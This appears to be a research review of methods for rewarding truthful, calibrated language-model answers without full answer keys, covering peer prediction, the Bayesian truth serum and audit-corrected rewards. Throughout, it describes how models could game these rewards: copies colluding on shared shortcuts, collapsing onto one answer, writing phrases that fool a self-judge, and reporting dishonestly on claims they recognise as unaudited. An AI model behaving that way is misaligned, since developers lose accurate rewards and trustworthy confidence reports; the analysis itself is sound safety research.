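added up over the other participants t and over all experts. Aₛ is its own answer and Aₜ is another participant's. If reading the first answer raises the expert's probability for the second from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, the first participant earns ln 5, or 1.6. The expert doesn't have to know the correct answer. The reasoning behind the score is that someone who understands a problem can help predict other people's mistakes, while someone who doesn't understand it can't help predict a better-informed answer.

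In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to restore its accuracy by training it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. The participants were four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and the only expert was a model with 135 million parameters. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades from a seven-billion-parameter judge that assessed the answers directly.

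Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the two kinds of score identify participants instructed to deceive. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew. They suggest that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so it relies heavily on the answer it reads, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more than it would harm a stronger expert's.

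Instructed deception is easier to detect than honest mistakes. The next table shows the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness.

| Size of the expert or judge (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but with the largest experts, wrong answers scored higher on average than right ones. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average scores and average accuracy varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Biographies and history, where developers most need a substitute for an answer key, are closer to the humanities and general knowledge than to mathematics.

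The first theorem proves that honesty is an equilibrium, and the highest-scoring one, if all participants and experts start from the same beliefs about how answers relate to each other. A second theorem allows their beliefs to differ, but it needs a large and diverse pool of participants and experts, which four copies of one model and a single expert don't provide. Neither theorem covers collusion, and Qiu and colleagues say a guarantee against it needs further research. In a test with four participants and a seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four participants were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

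The equilibrium result also assumes that the expert's probabilities match the answers participants actually give, but the training experiment kept the expert fixed. With a fixed expert that has the probabilities from the earlier example, honest models earn 0.05 on average, while two models that always say "true" earn ln(0.8/0.7), or 0.13. If the expert learned that every answer was "true", it would predict "true" with certainty before reading anything, and the reward would fall to 0. The advantage over honest models could be much larger with free text. Two participants that wrote the same strange sentence would probably earn a huge reward, because language models readily predict that text they have just read will appear again. Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of answers, so their model had little opportunity to learn such tricks.

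*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the determinant-based score instead. One model, the generator, answers questions, and several others, the discriminators, label each answer correct or incorrect. Each discriminator's score is the sum, over its peers, of the product of two determinants. The generator receives the majority verdict as feedback. The method adjusts the models' probabilities for particular outputs without changing their parameters. Chen and colleagues report accuracy gains of over 10% compared with existing methods on school science, general academic and graduate-level questions, and say that models with about seven billion parameters can match or outperform one with 65 billion.

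The discriminators are different base models, which should make shared errors less common than among copies of one model. The proof that honest reporting is the best strategy borrows Kong's argument, so it has the same gaps. Reversed labels earn the same reward as honest ones, and labels based on a feature that all discriminators can detect may earn more. The verdicts on standard tests were accurate, which suggests that neither problem occurred, but the models had not gone through long training on the reward.

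Neither method elicits confidence, because Qiu and colleagues rank whole answers and Chen and colleagues collect verdicts of correct or incorrect. Adding "90% sure" to an answer wouldn't make Qiu and colleagues' method a scoring rule for that number, since their method would reward the phrase whenever it helped predict the other answers, including any confidence written in them. The discriminators' verdicts in Chen and colleagues' method could serve as marks for a surrogate score, but the developer would again have to estimate how often the verdicts are wrong.

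### When the participants are copies or learn together

Several copies of one model would be easy to use as peers, but they share their beliefs, including the false ones. If two copies always reach the same verdict and say "true" 70% of the time, their multi-task score is 1 − 0.58, or 0.42, even if every verdict is wrong. This is three times the score of the independent models in the example.

When models state probabilities, shared beliefs can cause training to push calibrated models into extreme overconfidence. Suppose copies of a model all state 90% for half of the claims and 50% for the rest, and both numbers are correct. The program draws marks from these probabilities. One mark is "true" 70% of the time, two are both "true" 53% of the time, and three are all "true" 42.7% of the time. If the copies' errors were independent, these frequencies could arise only if the copies marked 90%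 of true claims and 50% of false claims "true". The program would therefore treat the first half of the claims as all true and the second half as all false. After the surrogate correction, the best reports would be 100% and 0%. More claims would not help, because the three frequencies are already exact.

Models from different developers don't make independent errors either, since they learn from much of the same text. The ten models that Pavlíček and colleagues compared came from eight families but often failed on the same claims.

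In 2017, Liu and Chen suggested that the comparison could instead use a classifier trained on the other participants' labels. The classifier predicts the right label for each item from the item's features, and the method corrects for random errors in the training labels. Under the method's assumptions, neither giving the same answer for every item nor reversing every answer is an equilibrium. But if all participants label claims by the same visible feature, the classifier will learn that feature too.

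Equilibrium proofs show that no participant can gain by changing its strategy alone, but training may not lead to the honest equilibrium. In the multi-task example, let r be the share of peers that answer by the visible feature, while the others are honest. Honesty then earns 0.14(1 − r) on average, and answering by the feature earns 0.5r. The two are equal at r = 0.22. Below that share, training makes honesty more common, and above it, answering by the feature takes over. Under the determinant-based score, the threshold is only about 7%, because answering by the feature when all peers do so earns almost 13 times as much as honesty when all peers are honest. Under the original 2005 method, always saying "true" takes over once about a third of the peers do so.

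When the peers are copies of the model in training, each update changes them too, and r is the share of the model's own sampled answers that follow the feature. A model that already says "true" too readily about familiar topics may therefore start above the threshold for that shortcut. If the copies were rewarded for their total score, even a low starting share would no longer protect against the shortcut, because the update would push the copies toward whichever joint policy scores highest.

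Reversed labels are less of a danger during gradual training. A single model moving from honesty to full reversal would have to pass through uninformative answers, where s = t and the determinant-based payment is zero. A model that starts out better than chance has no incentive to move toward that point. Chen and colleagues prove that their discriminators converge to an honest equilibrium, but they restrict each policy to the neighbourhood of a reference policy, such as an honest one. That restriction assumes much of what a developer would want training to achieve.

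*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) gives a theoretical analysis of participants that learn. Experiments with language models have so far used a fixed expert, a fixed set of answers, or policies that stay close to where they began. They don't show what happens when all the models are trained for a long time on a reward for agreeing with one another.

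## The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec introduced the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 for surveys about opinions, intentions and past behaviour, where only the respondent knows the right answer. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the respondents predicted. These predictions allow the method to score answers to a single question, whereas multi-task peer prediction compares reports on many similar claims.

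### Two reports and two scores

Let x be the share of respondents who answer "true", and let y be the geometric mean of all respondents' predictions of that share. The first part of the payment, the information score, is ln(x/y) for a respondent who answers "true". For a respondent who answers "false", the formula is the same, but x and y are calculated for "false".

Suppose 30% of respondents answer "true" and the typical prediction was that 20% would. An answer of "true" scores ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, and an answer of "false" scores ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. "True" scores higher, even though most respondents answered "false", because it was more common than predicted.

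The second part, the prediction score, pays a respondent who predicted yᵢ

x ln(yᵢ/x) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − yᵢ)/(1 − x)].

The prediction score is the logarithmic score of the prediction, averaged over the answers and shifted so that a perfect prediction scores 0. In the example, predicting 20% scores −0.03 and predicting 50% scores −0.08. The total score is the information score plus α times the prediction score, where α is a positive weight that the developer chooses.

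### Why an honest answer should pay

People who like a film usually give a higher estimate of how many people liked it than those who dislike it do. This is reasonable because one's own opinion is a sample of one from the population. Each respondent therefore expects her opinion to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the others predict on average, so reporting it gives her the highest expected score.

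The argument assumes that the other respondents are honest, so it shows that honesty is an equilibrium. It also has four premises:

1. All respondents start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed (a common prior).
2. Once the state of the world is fixed, their opinions are independent.
3. There are many respondents, so one answer hardly affects the averages.
4. Respondents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and different opinions lead to different beliefs about the others.

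*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012) uses an example that also applies to fact-checking. Suppose 70% of claims are true, and each respondent privately sees "true" for 80% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. A respondent who sees "true" should predict that 76% of the others also see "true", and one who sees "false" should predict that 34% do. In a very large population of honest respondents, the average information scores are as follows.

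| What the respondent sees | Answers "true" | Answers "false" |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| "False" | −0.79 | 0.14 |

The prediction score doesn't change this comparison, because in a large population it doesn't depend on the respondent's own answer.

### The premises applied to language models

Samples from one model with one prompt automatically satisfy the first premise, as Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. Models from different developers probably don't. In a companion paper, *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes remove the premise by asking for a prediction before and after the respondent sees the item. The change in the prediction reveals the respondent's opinion. A developer could easily do this with a language model by describing the kind of claim before showing the claim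 itself, but the method handles only two possible answers.

The second premise fails for different models because they share mistakes. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On mathematics questions that several models got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

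Samples from one model are independent once the model and prompt are fixed. But the "state of the world" in the proof is then the model's tendency to answer "true", which may have little to do with whether the claim is true. If a model says "true" in 90% of its samples about a false claim, an honest sample reflects that tendency.

The third premise is simple to approximate, since a program can draw 64 answers from a model as easily as four. However, the number of answers needed depends on the respondents' prior, which the developer doesn't know.

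Bayesian reasoning is harder to check. Shuo Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (2026), objects that the confidence a model states is sampled text, not a coherent belief. Training on the prediction score might improve the predictions, but if a model knew exactly how often it answers "true" to a question, every copy would predict that share correctly, whatever its own answer. No answer would then be surprising, so every information score would be 0. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that a model can't know this frequency while writing a single answer, but its incentive to answer honestly still weakens as it gets better at predicting itself.

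### A version for small groups

With three respondents, the original serum can reward lying. To score one respondent against another, Prelec's formula for finite groups leaves out both of their reports, so only one answer and one prediction remain. The formula smooths the remaining answer to avoid shares of 0% and 100%, so a single "true" counts as a share of two thirds. In the example, a respondent who answers "true" also predicts a share of 76%, so "true" counts as less common than predicted even when the remaining answer is "true". Witkowski and Parkes calculate that someone who sees "true" expects a total score of −0.45 for answering honestly and 0.30 for answering "false".

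Their robust version works with three or more respondents. To pay respondent A, the program uses B's prediction and C's answer:

1. It moves B's prediction up if A answered "true" and down if A answered "false". The size of the move is the distance from B's prediction to the nearer end of the scale, so 34% becomes 68% or 0%, and 76% becomes 100% or 53%.
2. It scores the moved prediction against C's answer, using the Brier score plus 1.
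3. It scores A's own prediction against C's answer in the same way and adds the two scores.

The method works because the average Brier penalty grows with the squared distance from the right probability. Suppose A sees "true". If B sees "false", B predicts a 34% chance that C will answer "true", but someone who knew both opinions would say 66%. If B sees "true", B predicts 76%, and the combined estimate is 80%. In both cases the right probability is above B's prediction. The two possible moves are the same size, so moving the prediction up always ends closer to the right probability than moving it down would. An honest answer scores 0.79 on average in the second step, and a dishonest one 0.66.

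This version still needs a common prior and independent opinions, and it accepts only true-or-false answers. Respondents can also easily exploit it by all answering "true" and predicting 100%. Each then earns 2, the highest possible payment, while an honest respondent who sees "true" in an honest group averages 1.61.

### How copies can agree on a surprise

The original serum has a similar weakness unless α is 1. Suppose all copies of a model answer "true" to every claim and predict that 50% will do so. Each earns ln(1/0.5) = ln 2 for the information part and −α ln 2 for the prediction part, for a total of

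(1 − α) ln 2.

At α = 0.5 this is 0.35. In the earlier example, an honest population averages 0.137 on the information part, and Mytsyk and colleagues show that the average total payment is always 1 − α times that average. Honest respondents would therefore earn only 0.07 on average. If the copies pretended to be more surprised, predicting 1% instead of 50%, each would earn 2.30.

No value of α makes honesty the single best policy for the whole group. At α = 1 the payments always sum to zero, so neither colluding copies nor honest respondents gain anything as a group. When α is above 1, an honest population loses (α − 1) × 0.137 on average, while copies that all answer "true" and predict 100% lose nothing.

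The scheme with false predictions is not an equilibrium, because a single copy would earn more by predicting 100%. The scheme is most dangerous if a developer rewards the copies for their total score. GRPO instead subtracts the group's average, so a group of identical reports produces no update.

Training can still move a model towards giving the same answer every time. Suppose 60 of 64 samples answer "true", but the typical prediction was that 50% would. "True" then earns 0.63 and "false" earns −2.08, so the update makes "true" more common, whether or not the claim is true. This continues until the predictions match the share of samples that answer "true". Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in large groups whose members predict as well as they can, no shared rule for answering earns a higher information score than honesty. Reversing every answer earns exactly as much as honesty, as it also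 does under the determinant-based score.

### Training a model on the serum's score

Mytsyk and colleagues trained models on this score to reduce sycophancy, the habit of changing an answer to suit the user. They used 800 true-or-false questions, each with a statement of the user's opinion. SmolLM3-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, answered each question 64 times and also predicted what percentage of people would say "true". The reward was the serum's score with α = 1, so training did not require knowing the correct answers.

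They tested the model on 100 other questions, with and without the user's opinion. The opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of the questions before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy when the user had stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. The table compares these results with those from other rewards.

| Reward | Change in answers that flip | Change in accuracy with the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
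| Full serum | −19 points | +13 points |
| Information part only | +24 points | −29 points |
| Prediction part only | −14 points | +11 points |
| Correctness, from labels | −18 points | +17 points |
| Small-group version | +11 points | −13 points |

Setting α = 0 leaves only the information part of the score, and copies gain most from a false surprise in this case. The model did collapse onto one answer in the format used for training. A second model, Phi-3, eventually did the same under the full serum, and the experimenters used correct answers to choose a version from before the collapse. Collapse is hard to detect without labels, because a model that always says "true" never changes its answer to please a user.

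Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain why the prediction part alone improved results, since that part doesn't depend on the model's answer. It therefore isn't clear how much of the full serum's success came from the incentive for honesty. They suspect that the small-group version failed because it rewards matching a peer, which lets a group shift together towards the user's view. Its rewards are also noisier. They ran each experiment once, and three of the five models they tried showed no significant improvement on these questions.

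They also say that their results "say nothing about correctness". The reward favours whatever the model already tends to believe when nobody is pressing it. SmolLM3 was usually right when not pressed, so resisting the user made it more accurate, but a model with a false belief would learn to defend that belief.

### The surprisingly popular answer

A related rule uses the same two reports to choose a group's answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose to "select the answer that is more popular than people predict". Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and predict that 95% will agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 92%, but only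 80% say yes, so the rule picks "no".

This rule doesn't pay respondents, so it doesn't reward honesty. Someone who wanted "yes" to win could predict that nobody would answer "yes". The rule can work well when people report sincerely. MIT reported that it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices.

The rule needs a minority who know the answer and know that most people will get it wrong. Questions about popular misconceptions may suit it. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) found that surprisingly likely answers were more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around such misconceptions.

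Broader tests have been less encouraging. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked five open models each question 25 times, on four sets of yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert subjects and future events. Choosing the surprisingly popular answer brought no consistent gain over taking a single answer. On 35 expert questions, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 80% of the time. That sample is small, but a rule that usually picks the wrong answer on some subjects can't replace a fact-checker.

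Theory also gives reason to expect trouble. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) considers models that make independent errors and do no worse than chance, and calculates each model's "prediction" from how often the models agree on other questions. Suppose two models are always right and two guess between two options. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is 2–2. Because the two reliable models always agree, the right answer's predicted total is 2.33 votes, against 1.67 for the wrong one. The wrong answer wins because it gets more votes than predicted, which makes it "surprisingly popular".

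Ai and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the surprisingly popular rule gives the right answer a smaller average lead than majority voting. In a simulation with two options and four models that were right 60% to 90% of the time, majority voting was right on 85.1% of questions and the surprisingly popular rule on 79.9%. The rule was designed for crowds with a systematic bias, and it reduces support for popular answers even when they are popular because they are right.

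Liu found a smaller loss on real data. Four language models judged 871 code-review items, and Liu combined their votes using several versions of the serum. All the versions were about one percentage point less accurate than majority voting, a statistically significant difference, but their expected calibration error was 21% to 32% lower.

Liu attributes both results to shrinkage, meaning the serum pulls extreme scores towards the middle. Suppose all four models agree and such verdicts are right 85% of the time. A plain vote share gives 100%, which is 15 points too high, and lowering it to 90% removes most of the error. In a closer vote, a similar adjustment can push the right answer below 50% and make a correct verdict wrong. A developer could get some of the benefit without the serum by shrinking all vote shares towards 50%, which improves overconfident scores without changing any verdict.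 Liu's experiment combined existing votes and did not train a model on the score, so it doesn't show whether the serum makes models more honest.

### From an honest opinion to a probability

Even if every premise held, the serum would reward a model for saying honestly whether it thinks a claim is true. A model that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure can both honestly answer "true", so the answer doesn't show how confident the model is.

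The prediction report contains more information. In Witkowski and Parkes's example, peers say "true" to 10% of false claims and "false" to 20% of true ones. They behave like a faulty fact-checker with e0 = 0.1, e1 = 0.2 and J = 0.7, so the best prediction of the share who will say "true" is m = e0 + Jp. A respondent who sees "true" predicts 76.4%, and a developer who knows the error rates can recover p as (0.764 − 0.1)/0.7, or 95%. A respondent who sees "false" predicts 33.9%, which gives a p of 34%.

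The serum doesn't supply those error rates, so the developer would need gold labels. The conversion would also fail on claims where the peers share a misconception. If 90% of the copies wrongly call a claim true, the best prediction of their answers is 90%, which the formula converts to an impossible 114%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models predict one another's answers much better than they predict whether their own are correct, so training on predictions could leave a large gap between these two abilities.

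A developer could instead ask respondents to choose a level of confidence, such as 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, because the original serum allows any number of possible answers. An honest respondent would choose the level closest to her own belief. Each respondent would also have to predict what share of respondents would choose each of the eleven levels. If people at two different levels of confidence would make the same predictions, the serum would give them no reason to prefer the honest level over the other.

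This would elicit the model's confidence but wouldn't make that confidence accurate. Suppose all copies sincerely state 90% confidence in a set of claims, of which only 60% are true. Their rewards depend only on their answers and predictions, so they would get the same rewards if 90% of the claims were true. To correct the overconfidence, the developer would have to check at least some of the claims against evidence that doesn't come from the copies.

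## Checking a random sample against better evidence

Suppose a developer sends a random share λ of the model's claims to experts, who give each one a gold label. The developer can use these labels to estimate the grader's error rates, and can also use them directly in the reward. The audits add evidence that neither the model nor its copies produced, and they require no assumption about which mistakes the grader makes. They work only if the reward correctly combines the gold labels with the grader's labels.

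### Why mixing the labels is not enough

The obvious method scores audited claims against the gold label and all other claims against the mark. A claim then has a probability λ of facing the truth and a probability 1 − λ of facing the grader, so under the Brier score the best report is

q = λp + (1 − λ)m.

If the grader has a 20% false-positive rate and a 10% false-negative rate, a claim with a 95% chance of being true has an 86.5% chance of passing. Auditing 1% of claims moves the best report from 86.5% to 86.6%. Auditing 10% moves it to 87.4%, and even auditing half moves it only to 90.8%.

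Showing the judge the true answers to a small share of problems can still protect accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems, using the model's own judgment of whether its answer was correct as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the judgments of four models didn't prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the true answers to 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and with 1% accuracy declined only slightly.

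The same few gold labels would hardly improve stated confidence, because the best report would stay close to m.

### The corrected reward

The repair is to pay the score from the automated mark, S(q, z), on every claim and to add

[S(q, a) − S(q, z)]/λ

on audited claims. The added term replaces the score from the mark with the score from the gold label, and dividing by λ makes each audit stand in for all the claims that nobody audited. Suppose a model states 90% confidence and the developer audits 1% of claims. Under the Brier score the rewards are as follows.

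| Claim and mark | Reward if not audited | Reward if audited |
|---|---|---|
| True, passed | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| True, failed | −0.81 | 79.19 |
| False, passed | −0.01 | −80.01 |
| False, failed | −0.81 | −0.81 |

A false claim that the grader passed averages 0.99 × (−0.01) + 0.01 × (−80.01) = −0.81, which is what a perfect grader would have given it. The same holds for any claim and any scoring rule, because the audit happens with probability λ whatever a and z are:

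S(q, z) + λ × [S(q, a) − S(q, z)]/λ = S(q, a).

The proof doesn't depend on the grader's error rates. The average reward is still the true score if the grader is wrong about one topic and right about another, or passes some wordings more often than others. This holds even if the grader passes more claims when the model states high confidence, because the score from the grader's mark cancels out of the average no matter how the grader chose the mark.

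The audit correction therefore works even when the grader's errors depend on the item, unlike the correction for known error rates. In the Orrin Bridge example, the answer with an exact date earned about twice as much reward as the better answer under the correction for known error rates. With audits, it earns a quarter as much, the same ratio as with a perfect grader.

### The same formula in statistics

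Prediction-powered inference has the same form, using a gold sample to correct a grader's average. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals this way without assuming anything about the model that makes the predictions. They demonstrated it on data from fields including proteomics, astronomy and ecology.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) has the closest link to training. It fits a statistical model by minimizing a "rectified" loss, which is the sum of two terms. The first is the average loss over many unlabelled items, with predictions used in place of true labels. The second is computed on a small labelled sample, and is the average loss on the true labels minus the average loss on the predictions. If the loss is the negative of the score and the prediction is the grader's mark, the rectified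 loss has the same form as the corrected reward.

A developer can use the same audits to test a model. Suppose 70% of its claims are true, the grader's error rates are 20% and 10%, and experts have given 1,000 claims gold labels. Those labels alone give the model's accuracy with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Adding the grader's marks on 100,000 other claims lowers the standard error to 1.0 points, according to the variance formula of Chen and colleagues. In Fiedler's simulations, this method stayed reliable even when the grader's error rates differed between the models being compared. It uses gold labels on each model's own answers, which audits during training supply automatically.

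The sample used to correct the grader needs to be separate from the data used to train it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that if the same data are used for both, the prediction errors look artificially small. A developer who fine-tunes a fact-checker on the gold labels and then uses those labels in the reward would find few mistakes in that sample, even though the checker still made them on other data.

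### How much noise audits add

A reward of −80 on one claim in several hundred makes training noisy. For a given confidence q, the random choice of claims adds a variance of

(1 − λ)/λ × average of [S(q, a) − S(q, z)]².

The bracketed term is zero whenever the grader is right. At 90% confidence, it is 0.8 or −0.8 when the grader is wrong. At that confidence, if λ is 1% and the grader is wrong 15% of the time, the added variance is 99 × 0.15 × 0.64, or about 9.5.

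The developer could instead ignore the grader and give a reward of S(q, a)/λ on audited claims and zero on the rest. This reward also averages to the true score. If the model's 90% confidence is accurate, the added variance is 99 × (0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.81²), or about 6.5, so using the grader's marks has made the reward noisier. The marks reduce the noise only if the grader is wrong less than about 10% of the time. With a 5% error rate, the added variance when using them is 3.2.

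*PPI++* reduces the noise by putting a weight on the grader's score, S(q, z). The reward becomes the weight times S(q, z) on every claim, plus [S(q, a) − weight × S(q, z)]/λ on audited ones. Its average is the true score for any fixed weight, so the developer can choose the weight that gives the least noise. The table shows the added variance for claims with q = p = 0.9 and λ = 1%. The first two graders are wrong equally often on true and false claims. The third has GauntletScore's average error rates, which would make it wrong on 18.6% of such claims.

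| Reward | Grader wrong 15% of the time | Grader wrong 5% of the time | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited claims only | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Full weight on the marks | 9.5 | 3.2 | 11.8 |
| Best weight on the marks | 4.3 | 2.3 | 4.8 |

The best weights are about 0.40, 0.68 and 0.33.

Even the noisier reward can train a model to report its confidence honestly with fairly few audits. Suppose the grader's error rates are 20% and 10%, each claim has a 95% chance of being true, and the developer audits 1% of the claims. When two reports are compared on the same claims, reporting 95% outscores reporting 86.5% by two standard errors after about 23,000 claims, of which 230 have gold labels. One gold label can also correct the rewards of all eight responses in a group if they state different confidences in the same claim.

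Common ways of limiting large rewards would undo the correction. If the program keeps the added term between −10 and 10, the term reaches that limit at any confidence above 55% or below 45%. It then no longer changes with q, and the best report is m again, unless m is between 45% and 55%. When a whole group shares one claim, GRPO's division by the standard deviation shrinks an audited group's rewards back to ordinary size, which leaves roughly the plain mixture. The logarithmic score makes the problem worse, because one audited mistake at 99.9% confidence and λ = 1% changes the reward by 691 points.

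### What an audit programme would cost

The annotators who built JSFactCheckBench cost about $7.50 per claim. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgments by GPT-4, or 4 cents each. At those prices, marking a million claims with GPT-4 would cost $40,000, and getting gold labels from annotators to audit 1% of them would cost $75,000.

But the grader's marks may not be worth their price. If every claim were like those in the table, a grader that is wrong 15% of the time would reduce the noise as much as 5,200 more gold labels, which would cost $39,000. With a 5% error rate, the marks would replace 18,800 gold labels, worth $141,000. With GauntletScore's error rates, they would replace about 3,600, worth $27,000, and the developer would do better to spend the money on experts. These sums are rough because GPT-4 was grading answers to open-ended tasks, prices have changed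 since 2023, and a checker that runs several searches per claim costs more.

Developers who want audits only for a final test can calculate how many they need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas and warns that treating predictions as gold labels leads to samples that are too small.

### When the model can tell which claims face an audit

The proof assumes that the model can't tell in advance which claims the experts will check. If it can, the best report on an audited claim is

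m + (p − m)/λ,

cut off at 0% and 100%. On every other claim it is m. With λ at 1%, a model would state 100% confidence in an audited claim with a 95% chance of being true and 0% in one with a 10% chance. Elsewhere it would write 86.5% and 27%. It would then be dishonest about both groups, because the large correction on audited claims makes up for marks that the model is now exploiting separately.

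This can happen even if the model never finds a list of audited claims. Suppose experts check 2% of medical claims and 0.5% of historical ones, but the program divides every correction by an average rate of 1%. The corrections are then twice as large as they should be in medicine and half as large in history. For a claim with a 95% chance of being true, the best report is 100% in medicine and 90.8% in history. Dividing by 0.02 for medicine and 0.005 for history makes 95% the best report for both. A fixed set of audit questions is riskier still, since a model that sees them repeatedly can learn to recognise them.

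### When the report affects the chance of an audit

A developer may want to audit confident claims more often, because confident errors do the most harm. This is safe if the program divides by the audit probability it used for that report. The average score then equals the true score at every q, so the model gains nothing by changing its chance of an audit.

Dividing by the chance of an audit can't correct the scores of reports that are never audited. Suppose experts check only claims stated with at least 90% confidence. The dated answer about the Orrin Bridge has a 30% chance of being true and an 80% chance of passing. If the model reports 90%, it is scored against the truth and averages −0.57. Reports below 90% are scored against the grader's marks, so 80% averages −0.16 and an honest 30% averages −0.41. The model would therefore report 80%. Every possible report needs some chance of an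 audit, but a very small chance makes the correction very large.

### When the gold labels are wrong

When the gold labels are imperfect, the best report is the probability that the experts will call the claim true. If the experts err 5% of the time in each direction, the best report for a claim with a 95% chance of being true is 90.5%. This is closer to 95% than the 86.5% that the automated grader would produce, but no number of extra audits will close the remaining gap.

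Mistakes that the experts share with the grader do more damage, because the correction changes the reward only when the two disagree. If the experts read the same outdated page as the fact-checker, or see its verdict and defer to it, the added term is zero and the reward favours m. Gold labels sometimes come partly from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of judges for self-improving agents, human experts scored only 15 of the 54 test directories for code quality, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39.

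Experts also can't settle every claim. JSFactCheckBench's annotators could not decide 29% of their claims from the evidence. If the program skips the correction whenever experts are undecided, those claims keep the score from the automated mark. The model would still score best by reporting m on obscure subjects, where readers are least able to check its claims.

### Spot checks against peer prediction

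A developer with a few gold labels could also use peer prediction to reward unaudited claims. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) found that this can require more audits than giving every unaudited claim the same reward.

Their main example is a class in which students grade one another's essays. Judging an essay's quality takes careful reading, but its length and grammatical mistakes are visible at a glance. A peer prediction method that uses only the students' reports, without advance information about how honest reports would be distributed, can't distinguish grades based on quality from grades based on these surface features. Gao and colleagues prove that for every such method there are situations where all the students prefer to coordinate on the signal that takes less effort. Judging claims by whether they contain a number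 is a similar shortcut.

They then add teaching assistants, who can grade some essays reliably. Suppose the effort of careful reading is as bad for a student as losing 1 point, and careful reading earns 10 points more than glancing on a checked essay. If unchecked essays earn a flat reward, careful reading is worthwhile once the assistants check 1 ÷ 10, or 10%, of the essays, whatever the other students do. Now suppose peer prediction sets the reward for unchecked essays, and coordinating on grammar earns everyone 4 points more on those essays than honesty does. For the honest equilibrium to leave students at least as well off as the grammar one, the share of checked essays c must satisfy 10c − 1 ≥ 4(1 − c), so the assistants must check about 36%.

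The theorem assumes that payments add up over essays and follow a fixed formula, that students use the same strategy on every essay, and that the chance of a check doesn't depend on their reports. It also assumes that the signal students could coordinate on takes no effort to observe, is unrelated to quality and looks the same to everyone. Finally, if judging quality took no effort and no essays were checked, every student would have to earn more by coordinating on that signal than by reporting honestly. Gao and colleagues show that all the peer prediction methods they knew of that need no prior knowledge of the reports meet this last condition, given a suitable payment for checked essays. For some methods in which students also report predictions, the result requires a symmetric scoring rule. The journal version, *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground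 truth* (2019), dropped the original subtitle, "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse".

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the general claim. They point out that larger payments can make the necessary share of checks arbitrarily small, and that ranking participants in a tournament often motivates effort better than adding up payments. They also argue that the theorem assumes much of its conclusion. When effort is no burden, any positive share of checks makes honesty more profitable, so assuming that peer prediction fails in that case amounts to assuming that it can't replace any checks.

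In one simulation, 50 workers labelled 500 items. At a moderate level of effort, two simple methods that reward agreement motivated the workers better than checking 60% of the items would have. The determinant-based score did badly because it was noisy. But lazy workers answered at random, so they had no shortcut to coordinate on, and all the workers reported honestly.

Xu and colleagues accept that low-effort signals are still a strong objection, giving the example of people who label chatbot answers by how authoritative they sound. For language models, Gao and colleagues' assumption of a shared shortcut seems more accurate than an assumption of random errors. A model in training also isn't directly penalised for effort, so a flat reward would favour honesty at any audit rate, although a low rate would make the incentive weak and noisy.

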